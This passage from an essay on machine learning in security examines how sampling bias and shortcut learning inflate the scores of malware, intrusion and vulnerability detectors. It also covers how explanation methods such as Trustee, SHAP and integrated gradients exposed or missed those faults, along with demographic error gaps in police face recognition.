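| Inappropriate performance measures | The measures hide errors that matter in use | 33% |
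| Base rate fallacy | Researchers ignore how rare attacks are | 10% |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody discusses the limits of laboratory tests | 47% |
| Inappropriate threat model | Researchers ignore attacks on the model itself | 17% |

Counting pitfalls that were only partly present, sampling bias affected 90% of the papers and data snooping 73%. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 22% of the pitfall instances. Arp and colleagues wrote to 135 of the papers' authors. All 49 who replied agreed that their paper might suffer from at least one pitfall, but their answers matched the reviewers' findings only 63% of the time on average.

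Thirty selected papers aren't enough to estimate precise rates for the whole field, but they show that sampling bias was common in its most respected publications. None of the ten pitfalls concerns errors that affect some groups of people more than others.

### Apps from different stores

To measure how much damage the pitfalls do, Arp and colleagues repeated experiments in four areas of security. The Android experiment began with AndroZoo, an archive that then held more than 11 million apps from 18 sources. About 80% of the apps came from Google Play, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten virus scanners came from Chinese stores. Researchers who sample the archive without regard to origin will therefore get most of their benign apps from Google Play and most of their malware from Chinese stores.

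Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. The first also included 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese stores, Anzhi and AppChina, and the second included 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. At least ten scanners had flagged each malicious app. They trained a linear SVM on each dataset, using either Drebin's features or Opseqs, a feature set built from sequences of program instructions.

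The table shows the results. Precision is the share of flagged apps that are malicious, recall is the share of malware that the detector flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

| Features | Source of malware | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Chinese stores | 0.994 | 0.968 | 0.964 | 0.970 |
| Drebin | Google Play | 0.980 | 0.930 | 0.846 | 0.886 |
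| Opseqs | Chinese stores | 0.972 | 0.822 | 0.883 | 0.851 |
| Opseqs | Google Play | 0.948 | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.722 |

With Drebin's features, the detector missed 36 of every 1,000 malicious apps when the malware came from Chinese stores and 154 when it came from Google Play. Accuracy barely changed, because ten out of eleven apps were benign and the detector still classified nearly all of those correctly.

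The detector's weights help to explain the drop. The address play.google.com was among the five features with the most weight towards a benign verdict. An app that mentions the Google store probably came from it, and in the mixed dataset every app from Google Play was harmless. The address does not indicate whether an app steals money or sends spam.

The difference is unlikely to arise only because malware on Google Play has already got past Google's own checks and is therefore harder to recognise. Arp and colleagues also trained Drebin separately on three stores, with 10,000 benign and 1,000 malicious apps from each. F1 was 0.879 for Google Play, 0.838 for Anzhi and 0.807 for AppChina, so Chinese malware was no easier to recognise when the benign apps came from the same store. It became easy to recognise only when the benign apps came from a different store.

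### Source code and network traffic

In the other three areas, too, artefacts in the data made systems look better than they were. VulDeePecker is a neural network that looks for security flaws in source code. Arp and colleagues found that in its dataset of 39,757 code snippets, about a quarter of them vulnerable, some buffer sizes occurred almost entirely in safe code. Of the 116 buffers of size 32, for example, 115 were in snippets without a flaw. When preparing the data, VulDeePecker also replaces numbers with generic symbols and cuts each snippet to 50 symbols, which can make it impossible to tell whether a buffer overflows.

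They then trained a linear SVM that counts short runs of symbols and otherwise ignores the order of the code. At a false alarm rate of 2.9%, it found 96.3% of the flaws, compared with 81.8% for VulDeePecker, which has 18 times as many parameters. When they applied an explanation method to VulDeePecker, the symbols scored as important included brackets, commas and generic numbers. They concluded that VulDeePecker combines artefacts and probably does not use the order of the code, which training a linear model would also have shown.

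Arp and colleagues also tested methods for identifying who wrote a program, using 1,632 files that 204 people had submitted to a programming contest. Contestants copy personal templates from one task to the next, often without using the code in them. When the researchers deleted unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods fell by 48%. When they also deleted it from the training files and retrained the methods, accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original level. The methods could learn real habits of style, but they had relied mainly on the templates in the training data, which made contestants easier to tell apart.

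The last system, Kitsune, detects intrusions with a collection of neural networks that use 115 features of each packet. Arp and colleagues tested it on a recording of a small network being infected by Mirai, a program that takes over household devices. When the attack starts 74 minutes in, normal traffic seems to stop and the number of packets changes sharply. A detector that only counted packets in ten-second windows and flagged unusual counts caught 99.6% of the malicious packets at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, while Kitsune caught 88.2%. This result doesn't mean that counting packets would find Mirai in a real office, where the infection would be a tiny part of the traffic.

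### Testing on the past

Time can create sampling bias even when every app comes from the same store. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed this with 129,000 Android apps, the newer of the two collections that Melis and colleagues later used. A deployed detector meets only apps newer than its training data, but researchers usually shuffle the apps and test on a random portion, so the detector trains on some apps that are newer than the ones in the test. Malware comes in families of close variants, and a random split will probably put a few members of each family in the training set. A deployed detector also meets families that didn't exist when its training data was collected.

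Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) compared Drebin with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, in *TESSERACT*, an extended study of 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. About 10% of the apps were malicious, roughly the share they estimated for real Android apps in those years. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Test apps compared with training apps | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
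| Randomly mixed | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Some older, some newer | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| All newer | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Kan and colleagues warn of another sampling bias that creates a shortcut. It arises when the benign and malicious apps come from different periods. If the malware is older, any system function that Android introduced in the meantime appears only in benign apps. A detector can treat the function as evidence that an app is harmless, when it only shows that the app is recent.

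The proportion of malware in the test set also affects the result. For example, a detector that catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of benign apps will flag 80 malicious and 45 benign apps in a set of 1,000 that contains 100 malicious ones. Its precision is then 0.64 and its F1 is 0.71. If 900 of the 1,000 are malicious, the same detector flags 720 malicious and 5 benign apps, and its F1 rises to 0.89. Kan and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained Drebin on a set that was 90% malware. It scored 0.80 on newer apps with the same mix and 0.39 on newer apps with a realistic 10% malware.

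*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury et al., 2019) recommends three rules for evaluating Android malware classifiers: train only on apps older than the test apps, take benign and malicious apps from the same period, and test with a realistic share of malware. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT*, found that these rules are not enough. They compared two well-known datasets that follow the rules and cover the same years. When they trained the Drebin classifier on one year and tested it on the next, its F1 over time averaged 0.86 on one dataset and 0.70 on the other. In the higher-scoring dataset, nearly all of the benign apps came from Google Play, and 82% of the malware came from VirusShare, a malware archive.

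Bias can also come from how researchers date apps. They often use a timestamp inside the app's file, but the app may reach the public much later. When Chow and colleagues instead used the date AndroZoo collected each app, the performance of all five detectors they tested declined noticeably during 2017 and early 2018. The same detectors had looked stable with the file timestamps.

Recent measurements cover longer periods. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on apps from 2013 and tested them on apps up to 2025, from a collection of 858,859. Using features like Drebin's, a linear SVM had an average F1 of 0.900 on apps from 2014, 0.439 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 0.333 on apps from 2018 to 2025. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, scored 0.885, 0.395 and 0.289 for the same periods. The later figures varied so much between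 years that the gaps between the two models mean little. A method that updates a detector every month with 400 newly labelled apps scored 0.870 for 2016 and 2017 and 0.705 after that.

*Moirae* (2026) proposes a different way to avoid the decline, in which language-model agents judge an app by running it, without training on labelled apps. Their accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while the accuracy of one detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92.5% to 61.5%. But a language model available in 2026 has probably learned from text written after 2021, possibly including security reports on these malware families. If so, the comparison has the same flaw that Pendlebury and colleagues identified, and a fairer test would use malware that appeared after the model's training ended.

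### The same data with readable and opaque models

The second premise of the opacity argument is that models come to rely on shortcuts because nobody can inspect them. If opacity caused this, a readable model trained on the same data should rely on shortcuts less. An experiment by Chow and colleagues tests this almost directly, because it compares Drebin and DeepDrebin, which use the same features and differ mainly in whether the model is linear.

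They trained each of the study's five detectors on 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 10,000 malicious apps from other stores. They tested each one on 4,500 benign and 500 malicious apps from the same sources, and then on a set with malware from Google Play and benign apps from elsewhere. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Detector | Type of model | Same sources | Sources swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
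| Drebin | Linear | 0.899 | 0.082 |
| DeepDrebin | Neural network | 0.904 | 0.067 |
| MalScan | Random forest | 0.814 | 0.080 |
| RAMDA | Neural network | 0.844 | 0.061 |
| HCC | Neural network | 0.936 | 0.076 |

All five detectors scored below 0.18 on the swapped set, which is what a detector would score by flagging every app. They had largely learned to recognise stores, and the linear model did so as thoroughly as the neural networks. The result was similar when Chow and colleagues trained on benign apps from the other stores and malware from Google Play. Swapping the sources cut Drebin's F1 from 0.829 to 0.142 and DeepDrebin's from 0.856 to 0.116. The two models made the same mistake, though this doesn't prove that they rely on the same individual features.

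There is some evidence that neural networks lose more performance when the test data differ from the training data. DeepDrebin, a neural network, lost more than Drebin when Kan and colleagues tested on newer apps. When Chow and colleagues trained only on apps from the other stores and tested on Google Play, Drebin scored 0.415 and DeepDrebin 0.290. But in their year-by-year tests on the harder dataset, each model did better in two of the four years. Earlier work by the Tesseract group had suggested that neural networks would age better. Where a gap exists, it may come from the number of parameters, which the survey of shortcuts identifies as a risk, rather than from opacity, since a large model can be readable or opaque.

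Training chooses a model's weights without regard to whether a person can read them, so simple, readable models can learn artefacts too. In some cases the simpler model made better use of the artefact. The linear SVM beat VulDeePecker on its flawed data, and counting packets beat Kitsune. The small decision tree that Nadeem and colleagues trained on botnet traffic relied on connection start times, just as the opaque ensemble did.

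### Error rates for different groups of people

Malware datasets rarely record anything about the people affected, so the best measurements of how errors differ between groups of people come from face recognition. A face search raises alerts in a similar way to a security classifier, by comparing a score with a threshold, although it looks for a matching person instead of labelling something as malicious.

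British police use an algorithm from the company Cognitec to compare photographs of unknown people with the custody images in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm for the Home Office and describes the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a reference set of about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers for each combination of sex and three ethnic groups. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the reference set and 3,914 for people who were not. With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches.

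Differences between groups appeared once the laboratory set a threshold. The table shows how often a search for someone absent from the database returned a match at a threshold of 0.8, and how often a search found the right person at a stricter threshold of 0.9.

| Group | Wrong match at 0.8 | Right match at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

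The rate of wrong matches was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. The 0.04% rate for white people amounts to no more than one or two searches in the whole test, so the exact ratio between the groups is uncertain, but the laboratory found the differences statistically significant. At a threshold of 0.9 there were no wrong matches for anyone, but the system still found the right person more often for some groups than for others. The laboratory points out that a wrong match does no direct harm to the unknown person in the photograph, but may draw an officer's attention to someone in the database.

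The reference set was balanced, so its make-up can't explain these differences. They must have another cause, such as the algorithm's training data or the way its scores vary between groups, but the test doesn't separate these possibilities. An overall figure would have hidden the differences. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (2026) reports a baseline system for law enforcement that missed 21% of true matches overall, but between 11% and 50% depending on age group.

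### Uneven gains from adversarial training

Adversarial training, which is meant to make models less fragile, can make their errors uneven across classes. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under attack. According to *GF-Score* (2026), Benz and colleagues found in 2021 that the robust accuracy of adversarially trained image classifiers can vary by more than 30 percentage points from class to class. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) cites Xu and colleagues, who found that adversarial training can create severe disparities between classes while raising average robustness, and Ma and colleagues, who found that training against larger input changes widens these disparities.

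*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) suggests why adversarial training may protect some classes less than others. Pictures of cats look much more like pictures of dogs, birds and deer than pictures of trucks, so a small change to the picture is more likely to make a model misclassify a cat. Standard adversarial training minimises the average loss over all examples and ignores these differences. If a change to a malware detector raises robust accuracy by 20 points for nine tenths of the malware and lowers it by 30 points for the rest, the average rises by 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30 = 15 points. Training will therefore favour the change, and the remaining tenth will evade the detector more easily.

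These studies used images, whereas a detector usually has only two classes, malicious and benign. Robustness might be uneven across malware families as it is across image classes, and researchers could check by measuring it for each family before and after adversarial training. The proposed fixes change the training objective, for example by giving more weight to vulnerable classes or adjusting the strength of the attack for each class. Making the network's gradients easier to read wouldn't correct the unevenness. Adversarial training tends to make them more readable, so readability might even increase along with the unevenness.

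### Whether opacity creates bias or prolongs it

In these cases the faults came from the choice of apps, their dates, the training objective or the threshold, and changing the type of model made little difference. The evidence for this is strongest for shortcuts, where interpretable and opaque detectors trained on the same apps failed together. It is weaker for uneven errors, because none of these studies compared an interpretable face-matching system with an opaque one.

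The case that opacity prolongs bias is stronger, at least for shortcuts. Arp and colleagues write that security researchers usually apply machine learning as a black box, so spurious correlations often go unnoticed. They couldn't tell whether some of the papers they reviewed had this problem, because the researchers hadn't tried to explain their models' decisions. It was easy to find play.google.com among the weights of a linear SVM, but they described the explanations of VulDeePecker as "still hard to interpret for a human".

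But readable weights help remove a shortcut only if someone thinks to look for it. Researchers commonly used the original Drebin collection to test detectors, and Drebin's weights were open to inspection, yet Arp and colleagues still found a similar imbalance between app stores in the collection. Researchers found other shortcuts without explaining a model, by swapping the stores, deleting unused code or trying a simpler detector.

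Inspecting the model helps less with sampling bias, because its weights can't show which malware families are missing from the training data or that half the apps have the wrong date. Researchers found these faults by examining where the data came from and testing on apps from other sources and later years. Differences in error rates between groups of people are visible in a model's outputs, if someone records each person's group and has permission to publish the result.

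The police face search shows that such a fault can persist because of non-disclosure and lobbying rather than opacity. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy head of Britain's data protection regulator said that the regulator had only just learned of the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police forces knew that the system was biased and successfully lobbied to use it, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

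The Home Office has chosen a different algorithm, from the company Idemia, for a new national service. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests reports that the Idemia algorithm has settings with high accuracy and no significant variation between demographic groups. The laboratory found this the same way it had found the fault in the Cognitec algorithm, by running searches and comparing the results for each group.

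## Weaknesses that explanations have exposed

The fourth premise of the opacity argument is that explanations reveal a model's faults and let designers remove them. The best support for it comes from several studies in which an explanation exposed a shortcut in a model with close to perfect test scores. In all of them, somebody also had to know enough about file formats or network protocols to see that the model was using the wrong evidence. However, researchers found the shortcuts in Android malware detectors mainly by testing on apps from other stores and later years.

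### How Trustee builds a tree

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, developed Trustee, which trains a small decision tree to imitate an opaque network model. It needs only the model's training data and a way to ask the model for verdicts. With the settings they recommend as a starting point, it works as follows:

1. Trustee runs the model on the training data and replaces every label with the model's verdict.
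2. It draws a random 30% of the data, trains a tree on part of this sample and tests the tree on the rest.
3. Wherever the tree and the model disagree, it adds the input to the data again with the model's verdict, so later samples contain more of the inputs that the tree got wrong.
4. After 50 rounds of steps 2 and 3, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity and cuts it back to the ten branches that handle the most inputs.
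5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 ten times and outputs the tree that agrees most often with the others.

The last step guards against a tree that depends on which data happened to be sampled. When Jacobs and colleagues built 50 trees for one model without this step, a few agreed with the rest only about 80% of the time.

For a classifier, Trustee measures fidelity as the F1 score of the extracted tree, treating the model's predictions as correct. If the model flags 100 inputs, and the tree flags 90 of those and 10 others, precision, recall and fidelity are all 0.9. Designers can delete the features at the top of the tree, retrain the model and extract a new tree. If accuracy barely drops, the data probably contain other patterns that separate the classes about as well.

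An expert still has to interpret the tree. If the tree uses only two or three features, the model may have found a shortcut, or the task may be easy. Jacobs and colleagues point out that one shortcut is enough to show that a model can't be trusted, but a model may still be untrustworthy if none is found.

### A VPN detector that recognised the recording format

One of the models examined was a neural network that distinguishes traffic sent through a virtual private network (VPN) from ordinary traffic. It reads 784 bytes of each recorded session, and its published precision and recall were 99.9% or 100% for both classes.

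Trustee reduced the neural network to a decision tree with three tests, each comparing one byte with a threshold. The tree matched the network's output on every session in the original test set. The first test, whether byte 49 is 17 or less, alone classified about 98% of the sessions.

Recordings of ordinary traffic included an Ethernet header, which contains the addresses of the sending and receiving network cards. About 90% of the VPN recordings lacked this header, so the same information appeared at different positions in the two groups. In a typical VPN session, byte 49 is a code for the transport protocol, either 6 or 17. In an ordinary session, it is part of a network card's address and is usually larger than 17. Two machines had smaller values there, so the tree used another byte to identify their traffic. The difference between the classes came from how people had recorded the data,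 not from the VPNs themselves.

Jacobs and colleagues then tested the explanation by altering the three bytes in the VPN sessions to look like those in ordinary sessions. If the network followed the tree's rules, it should have misclassified every VPN session. The table shows the results, averaged over the two classes, along with those for wider ranges of bytes.

| Bytes altered | Precision | Recall | F1 |
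|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.889 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.831 | 0.757 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.753 | 0.555 | 0.398 |

Altering the three bytes made no difference. Many of the early bytes differ between the two groups, so a tree can match every verdict using only three of them, but the network could use others. The tree showed the right kind of fault but understated its extent. A designer who relied on it would have removed only those three bytes and kept a model that was just as unreliable.

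Altering the first 128 bytes, about a sixth of the input, cut the F1 score to 0.398. Average recall was 0.555, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Some of the drop may have occurred because random bytes make a session unlike anything in the training data, but the network evidently made little use of the other 656 bytes.

The VPN detector withstood the three-byte change because it used more evidence than it needed, but most of that evidence came from the recording format. Its robustness to a small change therefore did not show that it had learned anything about VPNs.

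### Heartbleed and other network attacks

Jacobs and colleagues also trained a random forest on CIC-IDS-2017, a public dataset of ordinary traffic and 13 kinds of attack, and matched the excellent scores reported in several papers. One of the attacks was Heartbleed, which exploits a flaw in encryption software to make a server send back pieces of its memory. Their test set, a quarter of the data, had only 3 Heartbleed samples, compared with 680,000 of one flooding attack, so they repeated the rare examples in training to balance the classes.

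The full tree had 899 nodes, too many to read, but three branches were enough to reveal a problem. The first test separated every Heartbleed connection from all other traffic by the size of the server's largest response. When the researchers deleted that feature, the total time between the server's responses did almost as well. They found in the recordings that the attacker's connections had always stayed open between messages, which produced high values for both features. The dataset contained only one version of the attack, so a model could recognise it without learning anything more general.

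They then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool. The responses were as large as before, but the connections were much shorter, and the forest detected none of the attacks.

Trustee's first rule would have caught the new attacks, because it tests only the size of the responses. The tree for the VPN detector predicted errors that the model didn't make, while the tree for the Heartbleed detector missed errors that the model did make. Yet the trees' fidelity was 1.00 and 0.99. Fidelity measures how often the tree and the model agree on inputs like those in the data, so even a very high value doesn't guarantee that they will agree on an altered input. In both cases the researchers used the tree to decide which inputs to alter, then altered them to learn how sensitive the model was.

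A third detector, nPrintML, takes 4,480 features, each a single bit of a packet header, and had an F1 score of 0.999 on CIC-IDS-2017. Its tree began with bits of the time-to-live counter. The attacks in the dataset came from outside the network and the ordinary traffic from inside, and the attackers' machines ran operating systems that start the counter at particular values. Shreekumar and colleagues had considered their model's use of this field a strength, but Jacobs and colleagues, who knew how the traffic had been generated, considered nPrintML's use of it a fault.

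Researchers deleted the counter and other prominent bits and retrained nPrintML until only one group of optional header bits was left, and the F1 score was still 0.990. But on about 4,000 connections from a real campus network, the original model's F1 score averaged 0.282, and it recognised none of the flooding attacks. The labels for that test came from another detection system and may contain errors, but these are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

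Trustee's results also supported the finding about Kitsune that Arp and colleagues had made by counting packets. Kitsune's anomaly scores for the Mirai attack depended mainly on the volume of traffic, and they fell to normal levels when Jacobs and colleagues slowed the attack down. Jacobs and colleagues found signs of a fault in all seven published systems they examined. They warn that these systems can't represent the field, because the study was limited to models with public code and data.

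### What MalConv looks at in a program

Trustee's trees work best when each feature has a fixed meaning. In a Windows program, the same byte position can hold an instruction in one file and part of a picture in another. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* therefore applies feature attribution to MalConv and adds up the scores for each part of the file.

They used integrated gradients with an empty file as the baseline, because MalConv did not react to an empty file. It gave a file full of zeros a 20% probability of being malware. MalConv represents each byte by eight numbers, so they averaged the eight attributions to get one score per byte.

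In one malware sample, the headers that tell Windows how to load the program influenced the verdict more than any other part. The program's code, where malicious behaviour is likely to be, also mattered, but less. Modern Windows doesn't read some of the bytes with high influence scores, and those bytes are the same in every program. A plot of the scores shows coloured cells near the start of the file, and it takes detailed knowledge of the file format to see that many of them have nothing to do with whether the file is malicious.

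The attributions alone would not prove that the network relied on these bytes. The integrated gradients method compares each program with an empty file, so it can assign importance to bytes that are the same in every program, even though such bytes can't help tell malware from harmless software. The stronger evidence is that changing only bytes in a part of the file that the operating system ignores altered the verdict on 52 of 60 malware samples.

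That result is stronger evidence of adversarial sensitivity than of a shortcut. The network may have learned a spurious correlation, as the paper suspects, but a network can also be sensitive to bytes that were never correlated with malware in its training data, as with the "adversarial bugs" that image researchers describe. Comparing the headers of the malicious and benign training files would help distinguish the two explanations.

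### Debugging a botnet detector

The tutorial by Nadeem and colleagues describes the same kind of investigation from the designer's point of view. Its example uses two models they trained on botnet traffic, an opaque boosted ensemble and a small decision tree. They used SHAP and LIME to explain the ensemble's decisions on 140 connections. LIME fits a simple model to the opaque model's outputs on inputs close to the one being explained.

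SHAP ranked the start time, source port and destination port highest. To check the start time, the researchers took a harmless connection that the ensemble had called malicious with 65% probability and moved its start time four weeks earlier. The ensemble then called it benign with 94% probability, although the connection's behaviour had not changed.

Seeing why the source port is a problem takes some knowledge of networking. The operating system usually assigns it arbitrarily, so it shouldn't indicate malice, but the infected virtual machines in this dataset used only a small set of port numbers. The destination port can be a legitimate clue because it often identifies the service a connection uses.

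Retraining without the start time and source port lowered the ensemble's balanced accuracy by 12 points, to 74.4%, and the tree's by more than 25 points, to 58.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Nadeem and colleagues regard this as an improvement because the earlier scores were inflated. They did not test the retrained models on traffic from another network, so the new scores may still be inflated.

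The result also bears on the first premise, that accurate security classifiers are opaque. The readable tree was less than three points behind the ensemble when both could use the shortcuts, and more than 16 points behind when neither could. A shortcut can make a simple model look almost as good as a complex one because the shortcut is simple. Nadeem and colleagues expect spurious features to make the trade-off between readability and accuracy smaller in security than in other fields, but in their example removing such features made it larger.

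The researchers also used explanations to investigate individual errors. SHAP attributed one missed attack largely to its destination port, 3389, which is used for remote desktop connections. Criminals often attack remote desktop servers, so an analyst would expect this port to raise suspicion, but it had pushed the score towards benign. The researchers had to examine the training data to find the cause, a sampling bias in which most machines using that port were harmless.

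By the researchers' measure, SHAP and LIME disagreed on the three most important features 25.5% of the time. SHAP attributed one false alarm mainly to the connection's state, while LIME gave the state almost no weight. Both methods gave weight to the start time and source port, so the disagreement did not hide the main fault, but a designer using only one method could have drawn a different conclusion about that alarm.

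### Domain names generated by malware

Some malware generates a long list of domain names and tries them one after another until it reaches its operator's server. Because the operator has to register only one of them, a defender would have to block them all. Neural networks detect such names with reported accuracies of over 99.9%.

Drichel and Meyer (2023), in *False Sense of Security*, reproduced one of these networks, which detected 99.98% of the malicious names and wrongly flagged 0.26% of harmless ones. They compared 20 explanation methods and used the best five to score each character of a name. Then they grouped similar explanations automatically and reviewed the groups by hand.

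They found five biases, most of them shortcuts or close to it. The network relied on a name's length, its number of parts, a common prefix and its ending (such as .com), all of which the malware's author can choose. It could also benefit from malformed names, since about 7.6% of the harmless names were invalid and none of the malicious ones were. These easy cases lowered the false alarm rate.

Drichel and Meyer confirmed each suspicion with statistics or an experiment. In one experiment, one simple change to the names caused the network to miss 74% of the 585,907 malicious names it had previously caught. Some of the features the network uses reflect real differences between malware and ordinary traffic, and resemble the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe. The explanation shows only which parts of a name the network uses, so an expert has to know which parts an attacker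 controls.

The repair reduced the network's performance. Drichel and Meyer retrained it on distinct, valid names and gave it only the central part of each name, which an operator must register. It detected 88.8% of malicious names and wrongly flagged 10.5% of harmless ones. It missed two malware families completely, because the discarded parts of the names had been the only useful clue to them.

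A larger test was more encouraging. The researchers trained the repaired network on data up to November 2017 and tested it on names from a company's network in April 2019. It detected an average of 85.7% of each family's names and flagged 0.5% of 311 million harmless ones. Those false alarms came to about 1.6 million in a month, so the researchers recommend judging a machine by many names instead of one. They also propose running the original and repaired networks side by side, because an alarm from only the repaired one may mean that an attacker is exploiting the original's biases.

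### Finding shortcuts without explaining a model

A shortcut has to be present in the data before a model can learn it, so designers can also look for it there. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, did this for 19 public datasets of encrypted network traffic. They object that methods like Trustee depend on the particular model and explanation technique. Their tool, BiasSeeker, instead ranks every field in the packets by how strongly it is associated with the label:

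AMI(X, Y) = (I(X; Y) − E[I]) / (max(H(X), H(Y)) − E[I])

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information between field X and label Y, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. H is the entropy, or total uncertainty, of each, and E[I] is the average mutual information after randomly shuffling the labels. Subtracting E[I] matters because a serial number that differs for every packet identifies each packet's label perfectly but is useless for new packets. Shuffling the labels leaves its mutual information unchanged, so the numerator and the score are both zero.

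An expert then sorts the highest-ranked fields into three groups. The first contains addresses, ports and server names, which may reveal how somebody labelled the data. The second contains timestamps and sequence numbers, which depend on when a session began, although the differences between successive values can be informative. The third contains fields that reflect the network's condition. Wang and colleagues compared the same applications on a fast, stable connection and a slow, unreliable one. Between the two connections, the distributions of TCP window size (the amount of data a machine is ready to receive) had a divergence of 2.36, compared with 0.06 for packet length. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero.

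To see whether models used such fields, they trained an opaque neural network and a decision tree on six of the datasets, with and without them. Blanking out the addresses and ports reduced the neural network's accuracy on all six, by 3.9 points on average, and the tree's by 3.6, so the two models seem to have depended on these fields about equally. Removing other suspicious fields had mixed effects and sometimes raised accuracy slightly. The test data came from the same datasets as the training data, so these figures measure how much the models used each field, not whether removing it helps on traffic from a new computer network. Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, report that pre-trained models for encrypted traffic perform poorly when shortcuts are absent, as they are in real use.

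BiasSeeker examines one field at a time, so it can miss shortcuts that depend on a combination of fields. If traffic is malicious exactly when two bits differ, neither bit is informative alone and both can score zero. A decision tree trained to imitate the model can reveal such a pair. Wang and colleagues warn against deleting every high-scoring field, because a server's name may be a valid clue for identifying an application but a fragile one for detecting malware.

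Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, found shortcuts in a dataset of 3.6 million connections to and from household and industrial devices. In six of the seven attack categories, 99.5% of the malicious connections came from a single machine. The dataset's creators had also recorded each kind of attack in a separate period. Roy and Minu then trained four models on the connections' behaviour (such as their size and duration), with and without the time of recording. The table shows the average of the F1 scores for harmless and malicious traffic.

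| Model | Behaviour only | Behaviour and timestamps |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 92.58% | 99.28% |
| Random forest | 92.59% | 97.37% |
| Neural network | 92.55% | 84.07% |
| Linear model | 90.62% | 90.62% |

Most of the scores in the first column varied by about eight points between random splits of the recordings, so only large differences mean much. The tree ensembles probably gained from the timestamps because a tree can test whether a connection falls within a certain period. A linear model has one weight for each timestamp and can't single out several separate periods. The linear model gained nothing from the timestamps. Its readability doesn't explain this, because the small decision tree that Nadeem and colleagues trained is also readable and did use the start time.

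Removing one shortcut was again not enough to raise the score. When Roy and Minu deleted the machines' addresses from the full feature set, the boosted trees' score hardly changed, from 88.36% to 88.07%. It rose to 92.58% only after they also deleted the port numbers and the details of protocols and applications.

### Repairing the data

If explanations help to fix a model, the repaired model has to do better on data it was not trained on. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) tests this most directly. It describes a tool for generating and recording network traffic, which lets designers collect new training data when an explanation reveals a fault. The researchers trained four models on traffic from a university campus to detect attempts to guess passwords on a web service, then tested them on traffic between commercial cloud providers.

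All four models had a perfect F1 score on the campus data but did badly in the cloud. Trustee produced a decision tree for each model, and the first test in every tree was whether the time-to-live counter was 63 or less. Almost all the machines that generated harmless traffic on campus had the same time-to-live value because the campus network was flat. The researchers therefore collected new data from a more varied set of machines.

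The new models relied on a different feature, the amount of data the server was ready to receive at the start of a connection. Overload can affect this value, but the researchers judged that it should be only weakly related to password guessing. For the next round, they made each guess use a separate connection and added more varied harmless traffic. The trees then used packet sizes, which made sense to the researchers as signs of repetitive requests. The table shows the F1 scores in the cloud.

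| Model | Original data | After first change | After second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Random forest | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| TabNet (a neural network for tables) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

Explaining the models clearly helped. When the researchers collected more data in the original way, the scores reached only 0.67 to 0.82. Deleting the two suspicious features worked fairly well for the two neural networks (0.91 and 0.89) but not for gradient boosting (0.58) or the random forest (0.63), so new data were a more reliable fix than removing features.

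The cloud data were no longer a fully independent test, however, because they had influenced the repair. The researchers decided that the second feature was a shortcut partly because the models were still doing badly in the cloud. Those low scores would also have alerted them to a fault without any explanation, and the trees mainly helped them decide what to change.

They also tried a different attack with another password-guessing program. The repaired models' average F1 score was 0.84 on this traffic and rose to 0.93 after retraining on both programs. The repaired models' trees had no longer shown any obvious shortcut, and the researchers found this weakness by running the second program.

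## When explanations mislead

The last section described explanations that exposed a fault. Researchers are more likely to publish those than explanations that showed nothing unusual, so it is hard to tell from published cases how often a designer would miss a fault. A more direct test is to plant a shortcut in a model, show its explanations to people who don't know about the shortcut, and see whether they object.

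### Shortcuts nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran this test on image classifiers. In a set of hand X-rays sorted by bone age, for example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every X-ray in the pre-puberty class. Their other planted signals were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, and their other datasets were knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They then added the signal to images that a model had put in other classes. If more than 85% of those images switched to the signal's class, they counted the model as relying on the signal. With sound models, fewer than 10% of the images switched.

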